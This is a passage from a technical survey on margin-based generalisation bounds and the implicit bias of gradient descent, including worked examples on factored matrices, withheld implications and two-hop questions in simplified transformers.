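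For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope stays between $-1$ and $1$ needs a distance of at least $2\gamma$ to go from $\gamma$ above a threshold to $\gamma$ below it. Such functions can therefore produce every pattern of highs and lows on at most $1 + 1/(2\gamma)$ points, which is 11 points for $\gamma = 0.05$ and 3 for $\gamma = 0.25$. Without a margin requirement, the number of points has no limit, because arbitrarily small wiggles would count.

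Bartlett also bounded the fat-shattering dimension of two-layer networks in terms of the margin. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $A$, and the input has $n$ numbers, the dimension at margin threshold $\gamma$ grows no faster than $A^2 n/\gamma^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the threshold divides this bound by four. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so Bartlett concluded that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network.

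The guarantee is very loose in practice. For a fat-shattering dimension of 100, 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the complexity term in Bartlett's theorem is 1.07, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Ten million examples would reduce it to about 0.1.

### Bounds for many classes

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a version for $K$ classes that uses the minimum margin $q$. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2t^2}$, every classifier in the set and every threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 satisfy

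$$\Pr[q \le 0] \;\le\; \frac{\#\{i : q_i \le \gamma\}}{N} + \frac{8K(2K-1)}{\gamma}\,R_N + \sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(2/\gamma)}{N}} + \frac{t}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The left side is the error rate on new inputs, with ties counted as errors. The first term on the right is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, including those the classifier gets wrong.

In the second term, $R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the score functions, which measures how well they can match noise. To compute it, we assign a random $+1$ or $-1$ to each training input, find the function whose scores correlate most strongly with these signs, and average that correlation over many repetitions. Dividing by $\gamma$ makes the term small when the functions can match noise only with scores that are small compared with the margin.

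The third term is needed because $\gamma$ is chosen after looking at the margins, and it is tiny. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. For 95% confidence, $t$ is about 1.36, so this term adds 0.006 with 50,000 examples.

The factor $8K(2K-1)$ is 1,520 for ten classes and 159,200 for a hundred. If $R_N$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it can be for linear scores with weights and inputs of length 1, then 50,000 examples and ten classes give a second term of at least 6.8, so the bound again rules out no error rate. The bound may still be useful for comparing classifiers if those with lower bounds also make fewer errors, but the proof does not show that they do, so this has to be tested empirically.

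For deep networks, the best-known result is by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Their complexity term is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{B\,R_A}{\gamma\sqrt{N}}, \qquad R_A = \Big(\prod_i \|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_i \Big(\frac{\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

$B$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and $A_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$. The spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For a ReLU network, the product of these norms is the layer-by-layer estimate of the Lipschitz constant $L$ from the previous section. The norm $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in the layer, so the second bracket is larger when many units have substantial weights. The number of classes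 now enters the bound only through the logarithm of the largest layer width.

Such a bound must include the weights because of the rescaling problem. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the raw margin alone would be invalid.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The raw training margins looked similar in the two cases, but after they were divided by $R_A$ and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins also ordered some datasets by difficulty. They were far larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, and about as small for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing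 it by the margin removed this growth.

### Margin distributions across layers

Comparing true and random labels is an easy test, because the difference in test accuracy is enormous. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They trained 216 convolutional and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. (A residual network has extra connections that skip over layers.) The networks differed in width, regularisation, learning rate and similar settings.

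Jiang and colleagues estimated the distance from each correctly classified training example to the decision boundary, using the approximation that Elsayed and colleagues use in training. They did this at the input and at three hidden layers, and divided each distance by the spread of the layer's activations. They summarised the distances at each layer with five statistics, such as the median and the quartiles, which gave 20 numbers for each network. They then predicted the generalisation gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers.

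The table gives $R^2$ on networks that the regression had not seen. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average gap.

| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
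| Output margins, normalised as in Bartlett and colleagues | 0.70 | not computed | not computed |

These results are strong, but they support the classical bound less than they might seem to. The output margin, which the theorem uses, did worst where it could be compared. The regression's coefficients also had to be fitted on networks with known test accuracy, separately for each of the three families. The range of gaps was wide, from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks, partly because Jiang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels for some networks and regularised others very heavily. A high $R^2$ is easier to reach over such a range than among networks that someone would seriously consider using.

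In a narrower comparison, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds, varying only the size of the random initial weights. They sorted each network's normalised training margins from smallest to largest and computed the area under the resulting curve. Networks with a larger area had lower test error, at least when averaged in groups of ten. Networks with many examples close to the smallest margin tended to do worse.

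### Comparisons of many measures

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of measures of generalisation, many taken from bounds like those above, and had tested most of them by averaging over experiments. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that an average can hide cases where a measure fails completely. They argued that if a theory explains generalisation, its predictions should hold under every change it claims to cover.

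They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples. For more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, they checked whether each of 24 measures moved in the same direction as the generalisation error. They scored each measure by its worst result over the different kinds of change. By this score, none did better than chance, and every measure, including some with good averages, moved in the opposite direction to the error 100% of the time under at least one change.

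This is a strict standard, and the detailed results are more mixed. Most measures remained reliable when the number of training examples changed. Measures based on the size of the weights did better than others when the learning rate changed. All the measures were less reliable when width or depth changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show how a valid bound on error can still explain that error poorly. The machine's error depends only on the direction of its weight vector, but one can correctly bound that error using the vector's length. The length is informative only because training finds the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Lengthening the vector after training raises the bound without changing any prediction. Similarly, a measure can track error across one family of networks but stop tracking it when the training method changes.

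*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition held the same year to find more general measures. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training set and returned a single number, which was meant to rank networks by their generalisation gap. The networks had either classified nearly all their training examples correctly or been trained to a fixed loss, so training accuracy was of little use for ranking them. Yet two networks with the same architecture and regularisation could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

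The scoring credited a measure for helping to predict which of two networks generalised better when the training settings, such as depth or learning rate, were already known. Detecting that one network was deeper would therefore not have been enough. The organisers based the final ranking on four hidden tasks, which used photographs of flowers, pets, clothes and the CIFAR-10 classes. They varied the tasks because many earlier measures had worked on only one dataset or for one kind of change.

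Later work helps explain why training margins can mislead. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied maximum-margin linear classifiers for two classes when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. One simulation used 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, with 15% of the examples in the smaller class. On test inputs, the logits of each class followed a bell curve that lay partly on the wrong side of the boundary. On the training examples, the lower end of each curve was cut off at the margin, because fitting the many free weights had moved every difficult example up to that point. This affected more than half of the smaller class's curve.

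Every training margin was therefore positive, but the classifier still made errors on new inputs from the same distribution. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in gene-activity data, image features and film reviews. In this setting, the training margins do not reflect the part of the distribution where the errors occur.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, are more favourable to margins. They proved a bound with a separate margin for each pair of classes, and use it to argue that test accuracy often keeps improving after training accuracy reaches 100% because cross-entropy training continues to widen the margins. In their experiments, though, ten networks with the same random seed, 100% training accuracy and almost no training loss differed noticeably in test accuracy. The networks differed only in which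 last-layer direction was assigned to each class, or in how the whole set of directions was rotated. Gao and colleagues suggest that swapping directions between classes matters because margins differ between pairs of classes in practice. If so, the smallest margin over the training set would leave out relevant information.

### The premise that fails under shift

All the bounds above make the standard assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The proof needs this assumption from its first step, because even for a single classifier fixed in advance, where no complexity term is needed, the error rate on a sample estimates the error rate only for the distribution that the sample came from. A wider margin reduces the complexity term but does not remove this restriction. The empirical comparisons also measured accuracy on held-out images from the same datasets,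 so they do not show whether margins predict accuracy on a different distribution.

One could add a term to the bound for the difference between the training and test distributions. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. This correction is valid if each input has the same correct answer under both distributions, but the distance reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the two sets of inputs do not overlap. If training contained no two-hop questions, the corrected bound would therefore allow an error rate of 100% on them.

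Zhang, Liu, Long and Jordan (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, use a less wasteful term that depends on the classifier and on the margin. Call the training distribution the source, $P$, and the new one the target, $Q$. Their bound for a classifier $f$ has the form

$$\text{err}_Q(f) \;\le\; \text{err}^{\gamma}_P(f) + d_\gamma(f) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source, with partial penalties for correct answers whose margin is below $\gamma$. To find the discrepancy $d_\gamma(f)$, we take the answers of $f$ as the correct labels and measure the margin error of every other classifier in the set on the target and on the source. The discrepancy is the largest amount by which a classifier's target error exceeds its source error. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target margin errors that any single classifier in the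 set can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. $f$ can be wrong on the target only where it disagrees with $f^*$ or where $f^*$ is wrong. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus the discrepancy. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms, with margin errors in place of plain errors, gives the bound.

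Computing the discrepancy doesn't require target labels, because the predictions of $f$ replace them, but it does require target inputs. We therefore can't use it to predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has collected yet. If the set of classifiers is flexible enough to contain a network that agrees with $f$ on every source input and disagrees with it on every target input, both by a wide margin, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is useless.

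The last term, $\lambda$, is even harder to check. Suppose the target contains the same photographs of cats and dogs as the source, but with the two labels swapped. The inputs are identical, so the discrepancy is zero, but a classifier with no source errors and wide margins gets every target example wrong. The bound still holds only because $\lambda$ is at least 1, since any answer that is right on the source is wrong on the target, and vice versa. Without target labels, nobody could tell this case from one with no shift. Users of the bound therefore have to assume that some classifier in the set does well on both distributions.

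### Predicting transfer from familiar data

Researchers can instead give up the guarantee and look for measurements on familiar data that correlate with good performance on other data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared 18 such measurements in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a poster for the ICLR 2026 conference. Some describe performance, such as training accuracy, test accuracy and the entropy of the predicted probabilities (how evenly the model spreads them over the classes). Others describe the geometry of the features in the network's last hidden layer, such as the effective dimension, which indicates how many directions the features of a single class occupy.

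In most of the experiments, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several learning rates, weight penalties and random seeds. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. They used this classifier's accuracy as their measure of OOD performance.

The effective dimension correlated positively with out-of-distribution generalisation in all 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and training data, with coefficients between 0.62 and 0.95. The coefficient ranged from −0.96 to 0.76 for ordinary test accuracy and from −0.75 to 0.85 for entropy. These two measurements are of little use for prediction because their correlations change sign from one architecture to the next. One sentence of the poster describes a larger dimension as the sign of failure, but this contradicts both the correlations and the proposed explanation,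 which is that networks that compress each class too far lose features that a new task may need.

Chou and colleagues then applied the geometric indicators to published models. For 20 architectures with two sets of ImageNet-trained weights in the PyTorch software library, they used the indicators to predict which set would do better on nine other image datasets. These predictions were correct in 73.02% of cases, compared with 37.22% for predictions based on ImageNet test accuracy.

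The second figure is well below one half, so the more accurate weights usually transferred worse. If both percentages cover the same comparisons and there were no ties, always choosing the *less* accurate weights would have been right in 62.78% of cases. Against this fairer baseline, the indicators' advantage falls from about 36 percentage points to about 10. The newer weights come from different training recipes, so the result may partly reflect those recipes rather than a general conflict between test accuracy and transfer.

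The poster's chart of measurements does not include a margin, so the poor results for accuracy and entropy do not directly apply to training margins. The test also differs from the one that margin bounds address, because Chou and colleagues trained a new final layer on labelled examples from each new dataset. They did not use the original classifier's predictions on the new images, many of which it could not have classified correctly because it had no logit for their classes. A high score therefore means that the features still contain enough information to separate the new classes after retraining.

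## How gradient descent can create a margin on facts never trained on

One can also predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from the training method rather than from measured training margins. Many settings of the weights fit the same training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs. If theory can identify which setting gradient descent reaches, one can compute its logits on any input. Unlike the bounds in the previous section, this approach does not require the training and test inputs to come from the same distribution.

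The argument has four steps:

1. When a network trained with cross-entropy loss can classify all its training examples correctly, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of a maximum-margin problem.
2. That solution has the smallest weights that achieve the required training margins, and the relevant measure of size depends on how the network factors its weights into separate matrices.
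3. The measure of size fixes the logits on inputs that never appeared in training.
4. One computes the minimum margin $q$ on such an input, and its sign shows whether the model answers correctly.

A training method's tendency to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data is its implicit bias.

### Why the weights settle into a direction

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The training data for a two-class linear classifier are separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. With separable data, once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the weights grow without limit. But the predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

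Usually many directions separate the data, and the shape of the loss determines which one training approaches. When the margin $q$ is large, the loss on an example is roughly $e^{-q}$. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of about 0.0067, roughly 150 times the loss of one with a margin of 10. Their influence on the next step differs by a similar factor, so the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the change. Doubling the weights doubles both margins and raises the factor to about 22,000. Late training therefore consists almost entirely of increasing the smallest margins.

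Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this leads. After $t$ steps, the weight vector is

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, and $\hat{w}$ solves the maximum-margin problem

$$\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that every training example has a margin of at least } 1.$$

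Finding the smallest weights with a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin with weights of length 1, because rescaling a linear classifier rescales its margins in proportion. The result holds for every starting point and every sufficiently small step size. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for $K$ classes and cross-entropy loss, which covers almost all separable datasets and requires every pairwise gap on every training example to be at least 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, still uses the linear case as a standard example of implicit bias, and stresses that the weights diverge and only their direction converges.

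Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies every logit by a fixed power of $c$. They proved that once such a network's training loss is low enough to guarantee that it classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of its normalised margin never decreases. They also proved that any limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, where the norm now includes all the network's weights.

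A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. To a first approximation, no small change to the weights reduces their norm without pushing some training margin below 1. If the problem is convex, every KKT point is the best solution, but the problem for a deep network is generally not convex, so a KKT point may fall short of that.

### One matrix or two

The maximum-margin problem minimises the sum of the squared trained parameters. If the parameters form a single matrix $W$, this sum is the squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$. A network that instead stores $W$ as a product $AB^\top$, and trains $A$ and $B$ separately, can compute exactly the same functions if the inner dimension is large enough. But the sum is now $\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2$, which changes which matrices $W$ count as small.

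A single number shows the effect. To produce $w = 9$ as a product $ab$, the cheapest choice is $a = b = 3$, for which $\frac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ is 9. The choice $a = 9$, $b = 1$ gives 41. In general the cheapest factors cost $|w|$, whereas storing $w$ directly costs $\frac{1}{2}w^2$. For matrices, the corresponding identity is

$$\min_{AB^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right) = \|W\|_*,$$

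where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $W$.

Every matrix is a sum of patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. A matrix with singular values 5 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values 3 and 4, since the squares add up to 25 in both cases. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it is 5 for the first matrix and 7 for the second. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore favours low-rank matrices, which are built from few patterns, while minimising the Frobenius norm does not.

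### Withheld implications about known people

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to derive margins on facts that a model never saw. Each person in the data has a fact, such as "lives in Paris", and an implication, such as "speaks French". There are $n$ city-language pairs, and everyone who lives in a given city speaks the matching language. For each pair, the training set contains both the fact and the implication for $m_{\text{train}}$ people, but only the fact for another $m_{\text{test}}$ people. The test is to predict which language each person in the second group speaks. The person, the word "speaks" and the language all appear in training, but not in this combination.

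The model is a transformer reduced to a single attention layer. Attention determines how much each token in the question contributes to the answer. For their main theorems, Huang and colleagues give the person and the relation fixed, equal weights. The logit of answer $a$ to a question about person $s$ and relation $r$ is then

$$W(a, s) + W(a, r).$$

The matrix $W$ is a table with one row for each answer and one column for each person and each relation. In a transformer, $W$ is the product of an output matrix and a value matrix. Theorists often merge the two to simplify their proofs, so Huang and colleagues analyse both versions.

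With one merged matrix, nothing in training favours one language over another for a person whose implication is missing. The languages occur only as wrong answers to the question of where that person lives, and all are equally wrong. Giving them different scores would raise the Frobenius norm with no benefit, so the solution sets all the language scores in that person's column to zero. The column for "speaks" raises every language's score by the same amount, so the gap between the correct language and any other is exactly 0.

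With two matrices, the solution that minimises the nuclear norm has a gap of at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right\}$$

between the correct language and every other answer. The proof assumes a regularity condition, which excludes certain asymmetric solutions that the argument from symmetry cannot rule out.

The two formulas for $W$ also give the gaps to the cities. The table shows all the gaps on a withheld question for 20 pairs, with one fully trained person and three others per pair:

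| Wrong answer | Gap with one matrix | Gap with two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Another language | 0 | 0.58 |
| The city where the person lives | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Another city | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| **Minimum margin $q$** | **0** | **0.58** |

The one-matrix model has learned that the question calls for a language, but it gives all 20 languages the same score. The smallest margin on the training data is exactly 1 for both solutions, so it could not have been used to distinguish them.

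The gaps in the table are relative to a training margin of 1, and they grow with the weights during training. When the smallest training margin reaches 10, the two-matrix solution gives the correct language a probability of about 94%. The one-matrix solution gives it at most 5%, however long training continues.

### Why low rank fills the untrained cells

With two matrices, each answer has a vector in $A$, each person has a vector in $B$, and the inner product of the two is their score in the table. The people with complete training data need vectors that score highly with both Paris and French. The simplest way to achieve this is for the vectors for Paris and French to share a direction. Training that then moves another person's vector towards Paris also moves it towards French. With one matrix, each combination of a person and an answer has its own number, and learning one number doesn't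 change the others.

The same effect appears in the norms. Take one fully trained person and one person with a withheld implication for each pair. Because of the symmetry between pairs, the part of the problem that matters reduces to a small matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & g \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns stand for the two people, and the rows for cities and languages. Each entry is how much a person's column favours the correct answer over other answers of the same kind. Training requires the three entries of 1 but leaves $g$ free.

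The square of the Frobenius norm is $3 + g^2$, which is smallest at $g = 0$. The square of the nuclear norm is $3 + g^2 + 2|1-g|$, which is 5 at $g = 0$ and 4 at $g = 1$. Filling the empty cell with 1 makes the two rows identical, which reduces the matrix from rank two to rank one. This lowers the $2|1-g|$ term by 2 and raises $g^2$ by only 1.

When three people per pair have withheld implications, the saving has to offset the increase in the nuclear norm from filling three cells. The norm is 2.91 if the cells stay empty and 2.83 if they are filled completely. It is lowest, at 2.73, when they are partly filled with $g = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, which is the margin in the table. The margin depends only on the ratio of fully trained people to people with withheld implications, and one fully trained person for every hundred others still gives a margin of 0.1.

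The calculation does not depend on what the answers mean. If the data paired cities with programming languages at random, the model would extend the pairing to the remaining people with the same margin, even though living in Paris does not imply programming in Java. Huang and colleagues call this hallucination, and call it generalisation when the paired facts are really connected. They found both in large language models. A positive $q$ here shows only that the model follows the pairing that defines the correct answers in the test.

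### The matching experiment

Huang and colleagues trained both versions on data with 80 people and 20 pairs. Each pair had four people, and as in the table, the training set included both the fact and the implication for only one of them. The training set therefore had 80 facts and 20 implications, and the test covered the other 60 implications. Both models reached zero training loss, but only the two-matrix model reached zero test loss, as the sign of the predicted margin implies. The weights confirmed the explanation, since the cells for the withheld implications were zero in the one-matrix model and resembled the cells for the trained implications in the two-matrix model.

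Huang and colleagues also used optimisation software to solve the two maximum-margin problems for a smaller case with 12 people and three pairs. The solutions showed the same contrast as the trained weights. This supports the claim that the norm produces the effect, because the software minimises the norm explicitly and has no training dynamics.

The experiment tests the sign of the margin better than its size. Any positive margin should give a test loss near zero if the weights are large enough, so such a loss does not confirm the value of 0.58. The theorem requires the inner dimension of the two matrices to be at least the rank of the best solution, which is 20 for 20 pairs, but the model still generalised with an inner dimension of 4 when three of every four people were fully trained.

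### Whether training gets close enough to the limit

The theorems describe a limit that training approaches very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that after $t$ steps, the training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. At that rate, the error in direction at step one thousand takes until step one million to halve, and until step one trillion to halve again.

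They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and observed the same slow changes:

| Epoch | Size of the weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss on held-out validation images more than doubled while the share of errors fell. Growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident, which can raise the loss by more than the drop in errors lowers it. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed most of the drop in errors.

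Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear models with an exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes improves the convergence rate from $1/\log t$ to $(\log t)/\sqrt{t}$. They also showed that if the loss falls too slowly as the margin grows, easy examples keep too much influence and the weights do not approach the maximum-margin direction.

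Lyu and Li tried a similar schedule on a network for handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate. By then the training loss had fallen below $10^{-800}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent and far below the loss at which ordinary training stops.

However, the sign of $q$ may be correct even when training has only roughly approached the limit. If the limiting solution has a positive margin on every withheld question, then all directions close enough to it do too, so the model answers correctly from some finite time onwards. The theorems do not give that time, but 20,000 steps were enough in Huang and colleagues' experiment. If the limiting margin is exactly 0, the languages would differ slightly by chance after a finite run from random weights, and the one-matrix model would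 pick one of them because of those chance differences.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

The result for deep networks guarantees a KKT point, whereas the margin of 0.58 belongs to the best solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined when the two coincide. Their answer depends strongly on the architecture:

- In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps approaches the best solution.
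- In two-layer ReLU networks, it may approach a point that is not even the best among its immediate neighbours. For some datasets this happens with positive probability from a random start, so it does not require a contrived starting point.
- In two-layer diagonal linear networks, where each hidden unit receives only one input, the limit may also fail to be a local optimum. If no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit, it is the best solution after all.
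- In networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do, this last guarantee no longer holds.

An inactive part of a network can cause such a failure. In an example from Vardi and colleagues, one hidden neuron grows without limit while the other never changes, so the second neuron's share of the weights shrinks to zero. A related problem can arise in a product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so if both are zero along some inner dimension, gradient descent leaves them at zero there.

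Huang and colleagues' two-matrix model is a two-layer fully connected linear network, which is the favourable case. But the model has one output per answer, and Vardi and colleagues proved their result for two classes and a single output. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to many classes under mild assumptions, and leave the proof to future work.

With one matrix and fixed attention, the maximum-margin problem is convex, so every KKT point is optimal and the proof that the model fails is complete. With two matrices, the proof that the model succeeds has a gap, because training approaches a KKT point that may not be the best solution, which has the positive margin. The experiment suggests that training does reach a suitable solution.

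Earlier theory on gradient descent with factored matrices is consistent with this. Soudry and colleagues report that, for an exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues linked the outcome to the maximum-margin solution under the nuclear norm, whatever the starting point, assuming that the updates and gradients settle into a direction. For a squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues expected the nuclear norm to govern the outcome only if training starts extremely close to zero and takes extremely small steps.

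### Biases, normalisation and attention

Most practical networks are not homogeneous. Many add a constant, called a bias, to the output of each layer. Suppose a two-layer network has a bias $b$ in its last layer and computes $vwx + b$. Doubling $v$, $w$ and $b$ multiplies $vwx$ by four but $b$ only by two, so scaling the parameters does not multiply the output by a fixed power of the scaling factor.

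Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size, also break the premise, because multiplying the weights just before such a layer by ten leaves its output unchanged. Transformers normally contain normalisation layers, so the theorem for homogeneous networks does not cover them. Lyu and Li left networks with biases as an open problem, although the normalised margin also kept rising in the ones they trained.

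Fixed attention is a further simplification, which Huang and colleagues removed for the one-matrix model. They proved that even if the model learns its attention weights, its test loss never falls below the logarithm of the number of languages, which is about 3.0 for 20 languages. The proof requires all the entries of $W$ to start equal. They have no such theorem for two matrices, because the interactions between three trained matrices are much harder to analyse.

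Newer work extends the argument to other tasks but keeps this simplification. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses the nuclear norm to analyse models that learn "A is B" but cannot answer the reverse question about B. It also studies a one-layer transformer with two trained matrices, and fixes the attention so that each of the two tokens in the question always has a weight of one half.

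Lin and colleagues, who apply the same argument to two-hop questions, compared their simple model with full transformers that have normalisation layers and learned attention. The full transformers were almost always right on the easiest version of the task, so the effect can occur even when the theory's assumptions don't hold. Accuracy fell as the number of relations grew, both in the simple homogeneous model and in a standard GPT-2, so the features that the theory leaves out cannot be the only cause. Lin and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not enough for the harder versions, and report that smaller starting weights or weight decay helped.

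### Other optimisers

The implicit bias depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum, or computing each step from a random part of the data, did not change the direction that gradient descent approached in their small examples, but using Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight separately, did. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, Adam classified every training example correctly but had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. Soudry and colleagues also cite a result that the final direction of AdaGrad, a related method, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

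This matters for language models, which developers commonly train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It also makes the one-layer experiment harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues say in their appendix that they used AdamW throughout the paper, but they also mention a different training scheme for the one-layer models. If they used AdamW there too, the experiment shows that the contrast between one and two matrices also appears with a different optimiser, but it does not directly test a theorem about gradient descent.

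Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, partly answers this objection. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a product of two matrices, this becomes a penalty on the nuclear norm of $W$ by the identity above, so the pressure towards low rank no longer depends on an implicit bias or on endless training. A penalty of fixed strength generally does not lead to the exact maximum-margin solution, so the value of 0.58 may not hold. AdamW also applies the decay separately from its adaptive steps, so the identity describes its effect only loosely.

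## Two-hop questions: equal training margins, opposite margins on new questions

Lin and colleagues apply the maximum-margin argument to two-hop questions. They count a model as generalising if the minimum margin $q$ is positive on every such question.

Suppose the data cover $n$ novels, each by a different writer, and each writer was born in a different city. Training includes two kinds of question. One names a novel $a_i$ and the relation $r_1$ ("author"), and its answer is the writer $b_i$. The other names the writer and the relation $r_2$ ("birthplace"), and its answer is the city $c_i$. The test question names the novel and both relations:

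$$\text{training: } a_i + r_1 \to b_i, \quad b_i + r_2 \to c_i; \qquad \text{test: } a_i + r_1 + r_2 \to c_i.$$

The writer is the bridge entity that links the two relations. Every token in the test question appears in training, but no training question contains both relations, and no training question about a novel has a city as its answer.

### One row of logits per token

The possible answers are the $n$ writers and the $n$ cities. In the model that Lin and colleagues analyse, each input token has a row of $2n$ logits, and the model adds the rows of the tokens in the question. The table of rows is a product of two trained matrices, so the relevant maximum-margin problem minimises the nuclear norm.

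Because the rows add, the logits for a two-hop question are the logits for $a_i + r_1$ plus the row for $r_2$. Training makes the writer's logit the highest for $a_i + r_1$. For the model to answer with the right city, adding the row for $r_2$ has to put that city's logit above the writer's, and the novel's own row has to have a larger entry for that city than for any other city.

Lin and colleagues add a third kind of training question, $b_i \to b_i$, in which the writer's name is both the question and the answer. They call these identity examples the "identity bridge". Without them, the maximum-margin solution has $q < 0$ on every two-hop question. Adding them makes $q > 0$ on every two-hop question, provided $n$ is large enough, even though the examples contain no information about novels or cities.

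### A numerical case

The first table shows a set of rows that Lin and colleagues use in their proof for training with identity examples, apart from small constants that do not affect any margin. These rows meet all the training constraints but are not the exact optimum. The lower half of the table shows the sum of the rows for each kind of question.

| With identity examples | Writer $b_i$ | Other writers | City $c_i$ | Other cities | Margin $q$ |
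|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for $a_i$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Row for $b_i$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Row for $r_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Row for $r_2$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Training: $a_i + r_1 \to b_i$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Training: $b_i + r_2 \to c_i$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: $b_i \to b_i$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Test: $a_i + r_1 + r_2 \to c_i$** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

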